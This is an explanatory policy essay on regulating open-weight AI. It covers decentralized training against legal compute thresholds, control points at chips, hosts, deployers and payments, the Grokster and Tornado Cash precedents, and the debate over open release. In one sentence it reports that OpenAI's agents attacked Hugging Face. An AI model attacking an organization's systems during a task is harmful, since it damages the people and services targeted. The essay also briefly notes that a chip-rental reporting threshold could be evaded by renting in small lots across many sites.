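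In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of machines train alone for hundreds of steps. The groups then share only the total change in their parameters, average the changes and resume from the same parameters. If the groups in the example did this every 100 steps and compressed each number to one byte, they would send 10 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds, after every 2,000 seconds of computing. Waiting would fall to about 4 per cent of the time, and total traffic would fall 400-fold. However, the groups' parameters diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient as more groups take part.

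The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on three continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run documented by early 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system tracked and rewarded contributions. The next table compares these runs with others and with the legal thresholds. The figures for models are estimates.

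| Model or threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (decentralized) | 6 × 10^22 |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (decentralized) | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computing to train as Covenant-72B. In *How Far Can Decentralized Training over the Internet Scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 2027 and the American threshold around the end of that year, and would catch up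 with the frontier in about five years. However, the first decentralized runs were tiny, and fast growth is easier to sustain from a small base.

Larger runs will also be harder to hide. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, a project would need about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed. If each participant owned eight chips, it would have to recruit more than 3,600 participants and probably pay them. Recruiting that many strangers can't be very secret, and so far identifiable companies have organized the largest such projects. When several parties develop a model together, the EU's existing guidelines usually make the coordinator responsible, or otherwise the group itself, according to Freshfields.

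A hidden training run by one organization is a more immediate concern for regulators than a run by volunteers. The November rule on rented chips applies from about 758 H100s per foreign data centre, so a Chinese developer could in principle rent fewer than that at each of about 40 sites and link the sites. Officials could look for the same customer, or its subsidiaries, at many data centres, but only if they collected the records in one place.

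### Chips, hosts, deployers and payments

People who run an open model need chips too, though far fewer than its developer did. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight Nvidia H200s. Renting all eight at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour. Cloud companies could check who these customers are, but they can't easily see what a customer is running without inspecting private data. The US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but those rules never took effect. Small open models run on a laptop, without a cloud company.

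Hosting sites are easier to regulate because there are few large ones. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models (UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*). Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether this would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI (NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Nvidia could afford to screen models for danger, but it sells chips that people use to run models, so it would gain from hosting as many of them as possible.

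Removing a model from a hosting site prevents casual downloads, but determined users can still get copies elsewhere. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but other copies remained. Users can also download models from hosts in China.

Deployers are the most promising target for rules on ordinary harms because they have assets, know their customers, and decide what an AI agent may do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes most controls on open models but accepts that firms providing access to them are often best placed to act. One deployer, DoorDash, told the congressional investigators that it already treats the outputs of Chinese models as untrusted and checks the actions they propose.

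In summer 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot (Lawfare). Liability based on a model's nationality would push companies towards American models whether or not they were safer, while liability for harm would encourage hosts to check each model.

Payment companies can cut off services that charge money. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) traced purchases from spam emails and found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised drugs, software and fake luxury goods in the study. Banks could likewise refuse to process payments for a website that sells access to a hacking model, but they have no influence over someone who downloads a free one.

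### Lessons from Grokster and Tornado Cash

The music industry faced a similar problem. Napster ran a central index of its users' files. American courts forced it to block copyrighted songs in 2001, and it then shut down. Grokster gave away software that let users find each other without such an index, so it couldn't stop any particular copy. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held Grokster liable anyway, because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright. It had courted Napster's former users and earned more from advertising the more they shared. Grokster closed that year and agreed to pay $50 million.

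The Court added that failing to filter out illegal files wouldn't be enough for liability if the software had substantial lawful uses and nothing else showed bad intent. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, a company that advertised a model for breaking into computers could be liable for its customers' crimes, but one that published a capable general model with weak safeguards probably wouldn't be. Lawmakers who want to change the second company's behaviour therefore can't rely on Grokster and would need a duty of care or a rule about release.

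The industry's victory removed Grokster, but file-sharing continued as users moved to LimeWire and then to BitTorrent. American recorded-music revenue fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2015, partly for reasons other than file-sharing, and recovered as paid streaming spread. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) found that British users didn't turn to legal services when internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, but did when providers blocked 19 other sites, and again when they blocked 53. Enforcement thus worked best when it made illegal copies inconvenient and a good legal service was available.

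Tornado Cash is closer to a model without an owner. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and its creators gave up the power to change the main programs. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the unchangeable programs weren't anyone's property, because nobody could control them or keep others out, so the Treasury couldn't block them under the law it had used. The Treasury lifted the ban in March 2025.

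Yet the sanctions on Tornado Cash had some effect while they lasted. Within days, GitHub removed its code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze money at the listed addresses. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found a lasting fall in transaction volume and the variety of users, although some activity continued. Prosecutors could also pursue the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges.

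The two cases suggest that governments can make an uncontrolled AI system less convenient and much less common in business. This helps a good deal when harm grows with the number of users, as it does with copyright infringement, but much less when one determined user could cause a catastrophe.

### The argument over open release

Open models benefit safety because outside researchers can study their internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without a developer's permission. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told a conference in Lisbon that visible flaws are also easier to fix, Cybernews reports. This is only partly true of open weights, because releasing a new version doesn't repair copies people have already downloaded. Open models also help competition, since customers who can switch to a free model depend less on a few large companies.

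Defenders also need capable models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open models to defend itself because it couldn't access frontier models that were capable enough. If a law restricted powerful models to large, approved companies, many hospitals and small firms would have to defend themselves with weaker tools than their attackers'. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed a letter against premature limits on open models, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft hosts the letter, and companies that sell cloud services or chips gain when more people run free models.

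The best reason to restrict the release of model weights is that a release can't be reversed. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can disable it the same day. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that cheap open models with removable safeguards leave defenders less time to prepare. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless governments could ban models that failed them. Critics reply that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

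The critics' reply is a strong argument against banning models that are already public, but a weaker one against requiring a test before publication. Whether such a test is justified depends on how much danger the model adds to what people can already download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk and found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't measured it. The marginal risk is small for a model only slightly better than existing free ones. A government would have good reason to stop the release of the first open model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, because that model would add a great deal of risk. Below that level, it makes more sense to leave release unrestricted and hold commercial deployers liable. Just Security similarly recommends choosing how to release a model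 according to its particular risks, instead of trying to keep public information from certain countries.

The American government can't impose such a test on most of the developers that matter, because they are in China, but it can offer their customers an alternative. Uren and Hedlin both want the United States to support its own open models, and Hedlin wants these to be safer than today's. A safer American model would have to match the Chinese ones on price and capability, since few buyers would choose it for its safety alone. Even then, criminals could still download a Chinese model.

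Only the Chinese government can readily stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Its aim might be to keep the technology from foreign rivals more than to protect foreigners from harm. But it could use the same power to require safety tests before publication, if it agreed with Washington on what to test.
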